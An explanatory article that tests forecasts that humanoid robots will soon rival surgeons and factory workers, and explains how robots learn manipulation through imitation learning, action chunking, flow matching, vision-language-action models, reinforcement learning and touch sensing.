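# Whether general-purpose robots can match surgeons and factory workers within a few years

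## What is being claimed, and what would make it true

A general-purpose robot is one that its makers intend to teach many different tasks on the same hardware. Single-purpose machines, such as an arm that welds the same seam on every car body, have worked in factories for decades. Many general-purpose robots now in development are humanoids, which have a roughly human upper body with two arms and move on legs or wheels. Companies are testing them in warehouses and car plants, and several company leaders have predicted that such robots will match or overtake people in surgery or factory production between 2028 and 2030. These two kinds of work have little in common except that both depend on skilled hands.

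### The surgeon claim

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made the boldest of these forecasts on Peter Diamandis's podcast *Moonshots*. Diamandis asked when Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, would be better than the best surgeons. According to The Independent's *Elon Musk says AI surgeons will be better than humans*, Musk answered, "Three years. And by the way, that's three years at scale." He added that there would probably be more Optimus robots that are great surgeons than there are surgeons on Earth.

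Musk's three years end in December 2028, because he and Diamandis spoke in late December 2025. The episode appeared on 6 January 2026, but in the transcript from The Singju Post (2026) Musk says a Tesla computing cluster will be running by the middle of "next year", and Tesla North's *Elon Musk Predicts Tesla Robots Will Be Better Than Surgeons* (2026) dates the same cluster to the middle of 2026. Diamandis also mentions a survey from mid-December. Fortune attached "by 2030" to the remark about robots outnumbering surgeons, which gives a defender of the claim at least another year. The earlier date is the fairer test because it follows from Musk's own words.

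Musk had made a looser version of the claim a few weeks before, in an interview with the investor Ron Baron on 14 November 2025. He said that Optimus would have a "superhuman" level of precision and would do "any medical procedure", perhaps including some that are too difficult for people, according to Becker's *Tesla robot will perform 'superhuman' surgeries, Elon Musk says*. He gave no date. The two versions also differ in substance, because a robot with superhuman precision could still be a poor surgeon. A surgeon's results also depend on deciding where to cut, noticing bleeding, and changing the plan.

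His reasons are partly about supply. Good surgeons are scarce, take many years to train, have limited time and make mistakes, whereas robots can be manufactured. This argument has some merit, because a program that works on one robot can be loaded into every identical robot, while each human surgeon has to start from the beginning. A fault in the program spreads just as easily. The date rests on a separate argument. *Elon Musk dự đoán robot y tế vượt bác sĩ phẫu thuật*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Soha, reports Musk as saying that software capability, chip performance and mechanical precision are all growing exponentially, and that together they will produce a breakthrough within a few years. But growth rates alone don't give a date. That would also require a scale for measuring how far today's robots are from surgeons and how much the three trends close the gap, and no agreed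 scale of that kind exists. Musk also said that countries without unnecessary legal barriers would leap ahead in access to care and its quality, so by his own account the timetable depends partly on regulators.

Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University's Grossman School of Medicine, told The Independent that the claim was "not credible". His main objections were that there is "too much human variability to permit accurate programming" and that it "will take years to compare outcomes to demonstrate equivalence".

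Taken literally, the objection about variability applies to robots whose engineers write out every movement in advance, but the makers of today's general-purpose robots mostly train them on examples. Part of the objection still applies to trained robots. Patients differ in where their blood vessels run, how much scar tissue earlier operations have left and how their tissue tears, so a robot has to cope with bodies unlike any in its training. Researchers can measure how well it copes, and Caplan's "too much" should therefore be read as a prediction about those measurements.

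The objection about comparing outcomes doesn't depend on how the robot works at all. Suppose that after some operation the best surgeons leave 2 patients in 100 with a serious complication and the robot leaves 1 in 100. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, the standard formula gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.02 − 0.01)²

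or about 2,300 patients in each group. That is for one operation, and before anyone has waited to see whether the cancer comes back. A robot could therefore be better than the best surgeons in December 2028 without anybody being in a position to know it.

Caplan also doubted that robots could outperform people in three years in "all areas of surgery", from cardiac to paediatric, which is a fair objection to a claim that names no operation. He said that plastic, burn and trauma repair "borders on art". That is harder to test, although independent graders could rate the results without knowing who or what had operated. He compared surgery with driving, saying that robots still could not drive taxis safely through city streets. That was a poor example in January 2026, when Waymo was already carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. His own forecast, that robot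 doctors will not arrive in any widespread way "for many, many years", has the same defect as Musk's November version, because it gives no date by which it could be proved wrong.

### The factory claims

Samsung Electronics' plans come closest to a factory that runs itself, though how close depends on whose description one reads. In March 2026, the company announced that it would turn all its manufacturing operations into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030 (Samsung, 2026). The announcement lists simulations of the production process, AI agents (programs that plan and carry out work on their own) for quality control, production and logistics, and humanoid and "task-specialized" robots, to be introduced gradually, for running lines, carrying materials and assembly. The announcement doesn't contain the phrase "fully automated" or any figure for how many people will remain.

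The stronger wording comes from press reports. *Андроиды выходят на смену*, a December 2026 article in the Russian business daily Vedomosti that cites Bloomberg, reports that Samsung's global network will move to full or almost full automation by 2030, with humanoids on the assembly lines and AI agents as foremen. *Samsung готується представити свого першого людиноподібного робота*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting from Головне в Україні, is milder and describes AI-based autonomous factories by 2030 and a gradual introduction of humanoids. Samsung declined to comment on the robot it reportedly plans to unveil in January 2027. It seems right to treat the AI-driven factories as the company's target and "full or almost full automation" as a journalist's account of it.

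Kris Hauser, who heads the robotics lab in Samsung's new robotics unit, said in September 2026 that the company would first automate more than 100 of its own factories, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Late to the race* (2026). Yang Seung-yoon, an analyst at Eugene Investment & Securities, told the same newspaper that validation of humanoids on production lines should begin in earnest in 2027. In either case, that leaves about three years between the first serious tests and the deadline.

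Shanghai aims to deploy 8,000 humanoid robots by 2028, but reports differ on where they will go. The target comes from an action plan for smart manufacturing that the city's economy and informatization commission issued in the autumn of 2026. In *上海：到2028年智能製造系統集成產業規模達1000億元*, from the Hong Kong financial news service etnet, the robots will go "into factories". Zhu (2026), in *Shanghai Targets 8,000 Humanoid Robots in Factory Push by 2028*, wrote of "industrial sites", and City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* has "active factory production lines". These are different claims. Samsung and LG, according to Korea JoongAng Daily, plan to send their first humanoids straight to their own plants to train them and collect data on their movements, so those robots would be in factories but might not yet make anything.

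Shanghai's target of 8,000 humanoids is modest. China's industry ministry put the country's output at about 20,000 in 2025 and more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, with over 100,000 expected for the full year, according to Global Times' *China's humanoid robot makers eye global expansion* (2026). At that rate, the target would take less than a tenth of one year's production. Counts of humanoids vary, though. City News Service cites the market researcher IDC for nearly 25,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, fewer than the ministry says China alone produced. Shanghai's plan also sets a target of 600 industrial robots of all kinds per 10,000 workers by 2028, the same figure as in the city's January plan, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to further boost advanced manufacturing* (2026). That is about one robot for every 17 workers, so the city's factories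 will still employ many people if it meets the target.

Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, has made a more modest and clearer claim. According to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026), the company plans to build 30,000 of its Atlas humanoids a year by 2028. Atlas is due to start parts sequencing that year, putting components in the order the line needs them, at the plant near Savannah, Georgia. Hyundai plans to have trained it to assemble components by 2030.

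### Terms for describing what a robot does

The case for general-purpose robots rests mostly on flexibility. According to Vedomosti, a dedicated welding cell in a car plant is cheaper and more reliable than several humanoid welders, but factories, warehouses and tools already suit human bodies, so a humanoid can in principle start work without a rebuilt shop floor and switch tasks when someone loads new software. Some jobs are also too small or change too often to justify the cost of a custom machine. A general-purpose robot therefore has to beat a person for some jobs and a cheaper dedicated machine for others.

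A general-purpose robot mostly has to be good at manipulation, which means grasping, moving, inserting, folding and cutting objects. One limit on manipulation is mechanical. A degree of freedom is one independent way a mechanism can move. A door hinge has one. An object in open space has six, because it can shift in three directions and turn about three axes, so an arm needs at least six joints to bring a tool to any point in its reach at any angle. The human arm has seven between shoulder and wrist, which is why a person can hold a cup still while swinging the elbow, and the hand adds twenty or so more. In keyhole surgery, the small cut in the skin acts as a pivot. A straight instrument passing through it has only four degrees of freedom, because it can tilt two ways, slide in and out, and spin on its own axis, so many surgical robots have a tiny wrist at the tip of the instrument. Extra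 joints give a robot more ways to do a task, but they also give its controller more values to set at every instant, so a long list of joints on a specification sheet isn't evidence of skill.

Who chooses those numbers matters most in judging a demonstration. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot's movements from a distance. *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (Curl, 2026) reported that two humanoids nicknamed "Surgie", from a laboratory at the University of California San Diego, performed surgery in July 2026 with no doctor in the room. Skilled surgeons were steering them remotely. The event showed that a humanoid body can hold and move surgical instruments, but not that a robot can decide how to move them. With shared autonomy, the robot carries out movements itself while a person makes some of the decisions and can take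 over. A fully autonomous robot works without that person.

An autonomous robot needs a policy, a trained program that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. Developers train many policies on demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task. Collecting these recordings has become a business, and City News Service describes a Shanghai company, ManiFormer, whose app pays workers to record their movements on real factory floors.

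Three measurements then describe how well the policy does. One is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task. Vedomosti gives about 98 per cent for Digit, a humanoid that moves containers in warehouses, or roughly two failures in every hundred containers. Hauser, in Khaleej Times' *Samsung Electronics plans to unveil first humanoid robot in January* (2026), said that factory owners would laugh at 99 per cent and want 99.99, a hundredfold cut in failures. That figure has been reported for one robot, Agibot's G2, which worked on an electronics maker's line during a 64-hour broadcast and had some six or seven failures in 64,828 operations. The result is for one task on one line, and a success rate means little unless the task and place are given.

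An intervention is any time a person has to pause, reset or correct the robot, or take over from it. Interventions need to be counted separately, because a helper who straightens a box each time it slips can turn a mediocre success rate into an excellent one. Cycle time is the time one repetition of a production task takes. City News Service reports that engineers from JAKA Robotics cut the cycle time of a robot arm handling boxes at a car headlight factory from 105 seconds to 28 within a month. Whether the arm is now fast enough depends on the pace of the line and on how long a worker takes to handle the same box.

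### Six things that a checkable claim fixes

A claim about robots can be checked if it is specific enough that people who disagree about the future would agree, when the time comes, on whether it came true. Six details matter most in making a claim this specific.

The claim should be clear about whether it concerns a task or a whole job. A surgeon's job includes stitching, but also examining the patient, choosing the operation and dealing with unexpected findings during it. The claim should also name the human comparison, because the average practitioner and the best one can be far apart. The best are hard to identify, since the surgeon with the fewest complications in a given year owes some of that to luck. In a ten-hour contest staged by Figure, an American robot maker, in May 2026, its robot placed 12,732 parcels on a conveyor and a human employee placed 12,924, according to Vedomosti.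 It is easy to read too much into this near tie, because the robot was compared with only one person, who also took breaks for lunch and the toilet.

A claim also needs to state how autonomous the robots are, including whether a person steers them, supervises them or is absent, and how many robots one supervisor looks after. It needs to state the conditions too. Vedomosti, citing Reuters, describes a robot that had learned an operation at one workstation but failed at the next, where the equipment, the layout of the components and the lighting were slightly different. In surgery, the conditions include whether doctors chose easy patients. Finally, the claim needs the number of robots, to distinguish a laboratory result from widespread use, and a date by which it can be judged.

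None of the four claims fixes all six.

| | Musk on Optimus | Samsung's own text | Shanghai's plan | Hyundai on Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task or job | Surgery, no operation named | All manufacturing | Not stated | Parts sequencing, later component assembly |
| Human comparison | The best surgeons | None | None | None |
| Autonomy | Not stated | "Autonomous production environment", role of people not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
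| Conditions | Not stated | Samsung's own plants | Factories in Shanghai | Savannah plant first |
| Number | More than all human surgeons | Not stated | 8,000 | 30,000 built a year |
| Date | December 2028 | 2030 | 2028 | 2028 and 2030 |

Musk is unusually specific about the comparison, the number and the date, but says nothing about the rest. Hyundai names its tasks for Atlas but doesn't say how fast or how reliably the robot must do them.

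### Two ladders of statements

The claim is much easier to satisfy under some ways of filling the gaps than others. For surgery, four versions cover most of the range, each with a deadline of December 2028.

1. *One step.* In a named operation on living patients, a robot carries out one step, such as stitching a cut closed, under its own policy. A surgeon watches and can take over. The robot does the step about as well as an average surgeon.
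2. *One operation.* A robot carries out the whole of one common operation, from first cut to last stitch, on patients whom doctors have picked as straightforward. The supervising surgeon rarely intervenes, and the patients do as well as an average surgeon's.
3. *One specialty.* A robot carries out the full range of operations in one specialty, on patients as they come, and handles complications without a surgeon. Its patients do better than those of the best surgeons in the field.
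4. *All surgery, at scale.* Robots do the same in every specialty, including heart, brain, paediatric, burn and trauma surgery, and more of these robots are at work than there are human surgeons.

Musk's words, read plainly, amount to the all-surgery statement. That statement implies the three milder ones, so it can't be more probable than any of them. Evidence for a milder statement also gives less support to the stronger ones. A successful trial of robotic stitching would settle the one-step statement but would be only weak evidence that a robot could treat a bleeding trauma patient alone. The widest gap is between one operation and one specialty, because the specialty statement removes the supervisor, includes patients who weren't hand-picked, and compares the robot with the best surgeon instead of the average one. Caplan's point about variability matters most at that step. His point that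 comparing robots with surgeons takes years already applies to a single operation, and nothing he told The Independent rules out the one-step statement. The San Diego humanoids don't meet even the one-step statement, because surgeons supplied the movements.

The factory versions run in parallel, with 2030 as the deadline.

1. *One task.* A general-purpose robot does one task at one plant, such as carrying containers to a line, with staff nearby to reset it. It is reliable and quick enough for the plant to keep it when the trial ends.
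2. *Several tasks.* The same model of robot switches between several tasks, including some assembly, over full shifts. It matches an average worker's pace and error rate and seldom needs an intervention.
3. *One plant.* General-purpose robots do most of the handling and assembly at a plant that makes more than one product, and people only supervise and maintain.
4. *A whole network.* A manufacturer with a hundred or more factories runs all of them with almost no production workers, and general-purpose robots do the work that those people did.

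Hyundai's parts sequencing in 2028 would satisfy the one-task statement, and its component assembly in 2030 would satisfy the several-tasks statement if Atlas also keeps up with a worker. Shanghai could meet its target with 8,000 robots that each do a single task or are still in training, so a large number of robots could represent a small achievement. Samsung's "full or almost full automation" is the whole-network statement, or nearly, but without the requirement that general-purpose robots do the work. That requirement matters because a company can also replace a factory's workers with conveyors, fixed arms and other single-purpose machines. Robots do about half of all tasks, according to Vedomosti, at Hyundai's innovation centre in Singapore, which opened in late 2023, more than a year before the company showed Atlas preparing parts. Samsung could similarly meet its 2030 date mainly with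 the "task-specialized" robots in its own announcement, without making the claim about general-purpose robots true.

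## How a robot learns to handle objects

One job on a parts line is to take a metal bracket from a tray and push it down over two pins in a fixture, which holds the bracket still while a machine drills it. The bracket's holes are a few tenths of a millimetre wider than the pins. A worker does this in a few seconds, mostly by feel, because the hand hides the pins just as the bracket reaches them. An engineer could program a fixed arm to do the job if every bracket arrived in exactly the same place. A general-purpose robot has to learn it from examples that contain the information the job requires.

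### Recording the task

Teleoperation gives the most direct recordings. An operator moves a matching arm or a pair of hand controllers, the robot copies the movement, and a computer stores the camera images along with the robot's joint positions and commands. Murooka, Nakajo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Tactile Foundation Models for End-to-End Imitation Learning in Contact-Rich Manipulation*, steered an arm with a 3D mouse through 32 demonstrations of each task and stored a reading every tenth of a second. The data already describes the robot's own movements, so nobody has to convert it. But recording an hour of data takes an hour of both the robot's and the operator's time, and the operator can't feel what the robot is touching.

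In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's list of gaps in how people operate robots to demonstrate tasks. Operators have no good standard way to feel forces at the robot's wrist, can do little with its fingers beyond opening and closing them, and get no sense of touch. Holson guessed from videos that the resulting skills are precise to 1 to 3 centimetres, which is enough to fold a towel but roughly a hundred times too coarse for the pins. An operator can still get the bracket on by watching closely and nudging it, but the nudging then becomes part of the demonstration the robot learns from.

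A person can record demonstrations without a robot by doing the job with a hand-held gripper much like the robot's. *SWAM* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) pooled about 47,000 hours of video and demonstrations, about 15,000 of which came from a device that joins a smartphone to a gripper. The phone tracks how the device moves, and a sensor measures how far the jaws are open. Operators can carry the device into any workshop, but they can also move it in ways that a robot's joints can't follow, so the collection software has to check that a robot could make the same movement. The person feels contact through the handle, such as a bracket touching a pin, but the device doesn't record it.

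Video of human hands is even cheaper but needs the most conversion. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes turning 1,933 hours of first-person video into 24,808 hours of synthetic robot data. Software finds the hand in each frame and replaces it with a two-jaw gripper, centred midway between the thumb tip and a point blended from the index and middle fingertips. It then erases the person's arm, fills in the background and draws a robot in its place, once for each of 15 robot types. People work faster than teleoperated robots, so the team slowed the videos down by factors of about 1.7 to 4. The conversion loses the movements of the ring and little fingers. It also can't recover force, because a hand pressing a bracket with 2 newtons looks much like one pressing with 20.

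Video is still useful without a record of the movements. In one of Zhou and colleagues' simulated tests, a model that went straight from general video to the robot tasks succeeded 34.6 per cent of the time in altered scenes. Training on the hand-held gripper videos before the robot tasks, without their movement records, raised that to 46.7 per cent, and including the records raised it to 51.3. Results like this explain why companies are investing in human video. NVIDIA (2026) calls human data the most scalable source of robot intelligence, and Nature Will (2026), a San Francisco laboratory, announced a model trained on more than a million hours of it but gave no success rates.

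Simulation can produce any number of brackets, with every position and force known exactly. NVIDIA reports that mixing a large amount of simulated data with a few real demonstrations raised success rates by an average of 38 per cent. Contact is harder to simulate accurately, because it involves friction, bending and sensor readings. Murooka and colleagues tested a spoon-sorting task both in simulation and on a real robot. A network pretrained on touch data sorted the spoons correctly every time in simulation, but 67 per cent of the time on the real robot. A network without that pretraining did better on the real robot, at 72 per cent.

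### How small errors grow

Imitation learning turns the recordings into a policy. In its simplest form, called behavioural cloning, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, write it as

π̂ = arg max over π of Σ log π(a_t | o_t)

Here o_t is the observation at step t, meaning the camera images and usually the joint positions, and a_t is the action the demonstrator took at that step. π(a_t | o_t) is the probability that policy π gives that action after that observation. The sum Σ runs over every step of every demonstration, and π̂ is the policy with the highest total. Training therefore favours the policy that makes the demonstrators' actions most probable.

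This objective scores the policy only in situations the demonstrators encountered. Good operators rarely hold the bracket two millimetres too far to the left, so the data contains few examples of what to do from there. The policy's first small mistake produces a slightly unfamiliar image, which leads to a slightly worse movement, and the errors build up.

A short calculation gives the worst case. Let d_t be the gap at step t between where the robot is and where the demonstrator would have been, and let δ be the policy's copying error in a single step. Suppose, as Lazzati and colleagues do in their analysis, that neither the policy nor the physics magnifies differences. The action is then off by at most d_t + δ. If each action is a push from the current position, the next position inherits both the old gap and the error in the action:

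d_(t+1) ≤ 2·d_t + δ, and therefore d_H ≤ (2^H − 1)·δ

where H is the number of steps. A copying error of a hundredth of a millimetre could become 10 millimetres after ten steps. Real robots usually do much better, partly because many of them take commands that name the position to move to. The old gap then doesn't add to itself, and ten steps produce at most a tenth of a millimetre. The trouble returns when the bracket reaches the pins. There a hair's breadth decides whether it drops or jams, and the assumption that physics doesn't magnify differences fails.

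One remedy, proposed by Ross and colleagues in 2011, is to let the policy run, collect the situations it drifts into and ask the expert what to do in each. A less demanding remedy is to disturb the expert's movements slightly during recording, so that the demonstrations contain recoveries from small errors. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) concludes that, in theory, this can work nearly as well without consulting the expert again.

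### Action chunks

Almost every large robot policy now outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of movements, before it takes in a new image. Two 2023 methods, ACT and Diffusion Policy, introduced this practice in its current form. The training objective stays the same except that the policy predicts k actions from one observation, π(a_t, …, a_(t+k−1) | o_t).

Lazzati and colleagues compared single steps with chunks on 90 simulated household-style tasks. The average success rate was 68.9 per cent with single steps and 89.2 per cent with chunks. On Tool Hang, a simulated task in which a robot assembles a small stand and hangs a tool on it, chunks raised success from 28.0 to 75.2 per cent. Of all their tasks, Tool Hang is the most similar to fitting the bracket.

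Part of the reason is that people pause. An operator who feels the bracket touch a pin may wait half a second to make sure of the grip. The images at the start and end of the pause look the same, so a policy that chooses one step at a time can't determine from them whether to wait or push. It gives some probability to each and may push too soon. A chunk that begins before the pause can include all of it. Lazzati and colleagues observed such pauses in demonstrations of opening a drawer, where people stopped at the handle before pulling.

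Chunks also slow the growth of errors. In the analysis above, they cut the worst-case multiplier from about 2^H to about (k+1)^(H/k), or from about a million to 121 for 20 steps and chunks of ten. They seem to help because the robot acts on older images, taken when it had drifted less, rather than because the policy makes fewer decisions, which is the usual explanation. Lazzati and colleagues built policies that decide at every step but use an image from several steps earlier, and on the 90 tasks these did better than chunks, at 94.0 per cent. On Tool Hang, though, the delayed policies reached only 51.6 per cent. The researchers attribute the rest of the chunks' advantage there to training on many different delays at once, which works like averaging the forecasts of several predictors.

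The drawback of a chunk is that the robot doesn't react while carrying it out. If the bracket slips during the third of ten movements, the robot still makes the other seven.

### Diffusion and flow matching

Suppose half the operators seat the left pin first and half the right. A network trained to output the average movement would aim between the two and might jam the bracket. Diffusion and flow matching avoid this by training a network to turn random numbers into one plausible chunk. In flow matching, as Lin, Shailesh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Vision–Action Shortcut*, set it out, training mixes a demonstrated chunk with noise and asks the network for the direction back:

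Ã = (1 − τ)·ε + τ·A

L(θ) = E ‖ v_θ(Ã, τ; C) − (A − ε) ‖²

- A is the demonstrated action chunk, written as a list of numbers.
- ε is a list of the same length, filled with random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero.
- τ is a random number between 0 and 1, and Ã is the resulting mixture, which is pure noise at τ = 0 and the demonstration at τ = 1.
- C stands for the conditions: the images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions.
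- v_θ is the neural network, and θ stands for its adjustable weights.
- A − ε is the correct answer, the direction from the noise to the demonstration.
- The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squared differences, E is the average over demonstrations, noise and values of τ, and L is the loss that training makes as small as possible.

For example, if a demonstration moves the gripper 4 millimetres, the noise is −2 and τ is ½, then in flow matching the mixture is 1 and the correct direction is 6, the demonstration minus the noise. Half of the way remains, so following that direction gives 1 + ½ × 6 = 4, the demonstrated movement. On the robot there is no demonstration to start from, so the program draws pure noise and follows the network's directions in a few small steps until it has a chunk of actions. Diffusion is an older, related method in which the network learns to remove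 noise a little at a time, usually over more steps.

The two-pin example is the standard argument for these methods, but it may explain less of their success than it seems to. Lazzati and colleagues checked their own diffusion policies and found little sign of distinct ways of doing a task.

### Vision-language-action models and world action models

A few dozen demonstrations teach a robot to fit a particular bracket in particular lighting, but not what a bracket is or what "the other fixture" means. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) get that knowledge from a vision-language model trained on a huge stock of pictures and text. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) added robot movements to such a model's vocabulary, so the model produced movements the same way it produced words. The American start-up Physical Intelligence introduced π0 in 2024. It kept the vision-language model and added a second,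 smaller network, the action expert, which generates chunks of movements by flow matching.

Physical Intelligence's current model, *π0.7* (2026), still has this design. It joins Google's open Gemma 3 model, with 4 billion adjustable weights, to an action expert with 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The company credits its training recipe more than the design. Developers usually train on pooled data from many robots first, then fine-tune on demonstrations of the target task. The Qwen team pooled about 38,100 hours of data, a tiny amount compared with the text used to train a language model.

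Training on movements can damage the knowledge a policy takes from its vision-language model. The Qwen team therefore keeps training its model on pictures and text alongside the robot data, and other developers prevent the action expert's errors from changing the vision-language model at all. A policy can also learn what Lin and colleagues call a shortcut. If a red toolbox stood beside the fixture in every demonstration, the policy may use the toolbox to guide its movements. To prevent this, Lin's team first trains the action expert without images, giving it only the instruction, the joint positions and the pose in which each chunk should end. They then add images through a narrow channel that must reproduce that end pose, which leaves less room for irrelevant details such as the toolbox. The method helped in real-world tests with moved cameras, different lighting and clutter.

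World action models add a prediction of what the camera will record next. Zhou and colleagues start from Wan, a model that generates video, and train it with

L = L_video + L_action

where L_action is the flow-matching loss above and L_video is the same formula with compressed video frames in place of the movements. Any video at all can train the first term, while only recordings with movements train the second. That is the main attraction, because video is plentiful. A network that has learned to predict how a bracket tilts when it catches on a pin has learned something about contact, even if nobody recorded the hand's movements. The action part of the model uses the video part's internal results when it works out its next 48 movements.

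NVIDIA's GR00T 2, presented at the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2026, also predicts video frames and movements together, according to Tianji Intelligence (2026), which built the two-armed robot for the demonstrations. Generating video takes computing time that a moving robot may not have. FAST-WAM, another model of this type, predicts video only during training and outputs just the movements when running on the robot.

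### Practice after imitation

A robot that learns by imitation picks up its demonstrators' habits, including hesitations and clumsy grips. Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *FORCE*, call the resulting limit the "imitation ceiling". Reinforcement learning can take the robot past this limit. The robot attempts the task many times, receives a reward when it succeeds, and adjusts its policy towards the actions that earned more reward.

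In the standard form, the policy maximises the average of Σ γ^t · r_t, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the only reward is 1 for seating the bracket after T steps, the attempt scores γ^T. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a ten-second insertion scores 0.37 and a five-second one 0.61, so this objective, unlike the imitation objective, favours speed as well as success.

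In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), practising with feedback from a world model raised a policy's average success rate on four real-robot tasks from 43.4 to 75.1 per cent. The policy improved most where imitation had done badly, from 22 to 68 per cent on a task with a laptop and from 33 to 83 per cent on one with a cup. Successful attempts also contained less corrective movement after practice, although the comparison isn't exact because different attempts succeeded before and after. In simulation, *Z-1* (2026) raised the success rate of π0.5, the 2025 successor to π0, from 67.4 to 80.6 per cent over 24 kitchen tasks.

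Practice takes a lot of time and effort, because somebody has to reset the scene, something has to detect success, and the robot drops many brackets in early attempts. Much of this year's work aims to learn more from each attempt. Zhang and colleagues first train a second network to estimate how much reward an action will lead to, then let the policy learn only from actions with high estimates, whether they came from the expert or from the policy itself. *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL*, a March 2026 post from Physical Intelligence, extracts a compact signal from the large model and uses it for fast practice on the robot. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) addresses the problem, described earlier, of the robot carrying out a chunk of movements without using new images. The large VLA is too slow to respond to every new image, so a small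 second policy uses the latest one to adjust each movement just before the arm makes it. If the bracket slips, the robot can correct for it within the same chunk.

### Hands, force and touch

A policy is limited by what the robot's hardware can sense and do. Most robot hands are still two parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s, which is good enough for the bracket. Fingers make jobs such as unscrewing a cap while holding the bottle easier, but they are hard to build. Tianji Intelligence names four difficulties with its 21-joint hand: play in the joints, damage from knocks, joints that don't yield when something pushes on them, and getting enough force out of a slim finger. According to the company, the hand presses with 10 newtons at a fingertip, returns to a position within 0.05 millimetres and lasts a million empty grasps. At one grasp every ten seconds, it would reach that limit in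 about 116 days of continuous work, and a hand that holds metal parts will presumably wear faster.

Force sensing lets a robot arm yield when a bracket jams. An arm that controls only its position keeps pushing toward the commanded point, and pushes harder the further away it is. An arm that measures the load on its joints can limit its push and yield sideways, so that the pins guide the bracket into place. Touch sensors in the fingertips add local detail, such as where the contact is and whether the part is sliding. *TouchWorld* (2026) lists slip, grasp stability, contact force and insertion progress as difficult to infer from vision alone.

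### Brooks on touch, and the evidence since

Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, argued in his September 2025 essay that video and teleoperation without touch will not produce dexterity. Machine learning's successes in speech, images and language, he says, relied on structure that people had built in, not on raw data alone. Speech systems cut sound into short frames and frequency bands, a technique engineers had developed for telephone networks. Image networks keep neighbouring pixels together, and language models start from text that software has already split into meaningful pieces. In each case people had long known how to capture, store and play back the signal, but nobody had such a technology for touch.

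Brooks then argues that human dexterity depends on touch. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment at Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. Brooks concludes that Figure and Tesla, which had announced that they would train humanoids on video of people, were collecting the wrong data. He suspects that they are also learning the wrong thing, because people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch as they go, whereas a policy maps each sensation straight to a movement. By his rule of thumb, the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Brooks has a stake in this because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots.

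The match experiment supports a weaker conclusion than he draws from it. It shows that numb fingertips make the job slow and awkward, but the woman did light the match. She could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles, so the experiment can't show what a hand could do with vision alone.

Later tests mostly support Brooks on the value of touch. Han, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a network on about 4,000 hours of touch recordings and added its output to four existing policies, which they tested on 26 real tasks chosen because touch matters in them. The score for π0.5 rose from 48.1 to 69.9 per cent, and the others gained between 14 and 25 points. Adding the raw sensor signal instead produced gains at most about half as large. This fits Brooks's point about preparing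 the signal, because the network first maps every sensor onto a standard fingertip and learns to predict missing parts of a reading. The scores include values such as 3.75 per cent, which 20 all-or-nothing attempts can't produce, so the scoring probably gave credit for partly finished tasks, and rates of complete success may be lower.

Murooka and colleagues, who tested other groups' touch networks rather than their own, got more mixed results. Across four real tasks, their policies succeeded 54.2 per cent of the time with touch sensors and 39.6 per cent with a camera on the gripper, with 144 attempts for each. The best of seven pretrained touch networks reached 67.4 per cent, but three of the seven did worse than a plain network. Adding touch may not require a huge archive of training data. *SimpleTouch* (2026) added it to π0.5 with 50 demonstrations per task and reached 71.3 per cent on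 four real tasks, 8.8 points ahead of a policy given large-scale touch training. *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a review, also concludes that touch improves VLAs on tasks with a lot of contact.

In simulation, touch has greatly improved insertion, the job in the bracket example. Murooka and colleagues' simulated robot slid a plate into a narrow slit in 3.3 per cent of attempts with the camera and 66.7 per cent with touch. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision-Tactile-Language-Action Models*, used a general-purpose model to steer a simulated arm, and adding touch raised its success at fitting a tube into a hole from 31 to 99 per cent. Touch has helped much less with insertion on real robots. In Han and colleagues' tests, π0.5 put a straw in place 30 per cent of the time without touch, 30 per cent with the raw touch signal and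 41 per cent with the processed one.

Other evidence counts against Brooks. His premise that nobody can record and store touch is out of date, since Han and colleagues recorded it with gloves worn by people and with robot hands, and one network handles three kinds of sensor. His statement that visual data alone "can't possibly be enough" was also too strong. Without touch, π0.5 scored 79 per cent on twisting off caps and 68 per cent on moving eggs in the same tests. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence announced that it had solved a series of very difficult manipulation challenges by fine-tuning its latest model. The announcement's title mentions the "Robot Olympics", Holson's name for fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do, which Brooks had cited as a test for humanoids. π0.7 has since folded laundry on a robot for which the company had no laundry data, but this is a weaker counterexample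 because Holson had already explained that folding needs neither touch nor much precision.

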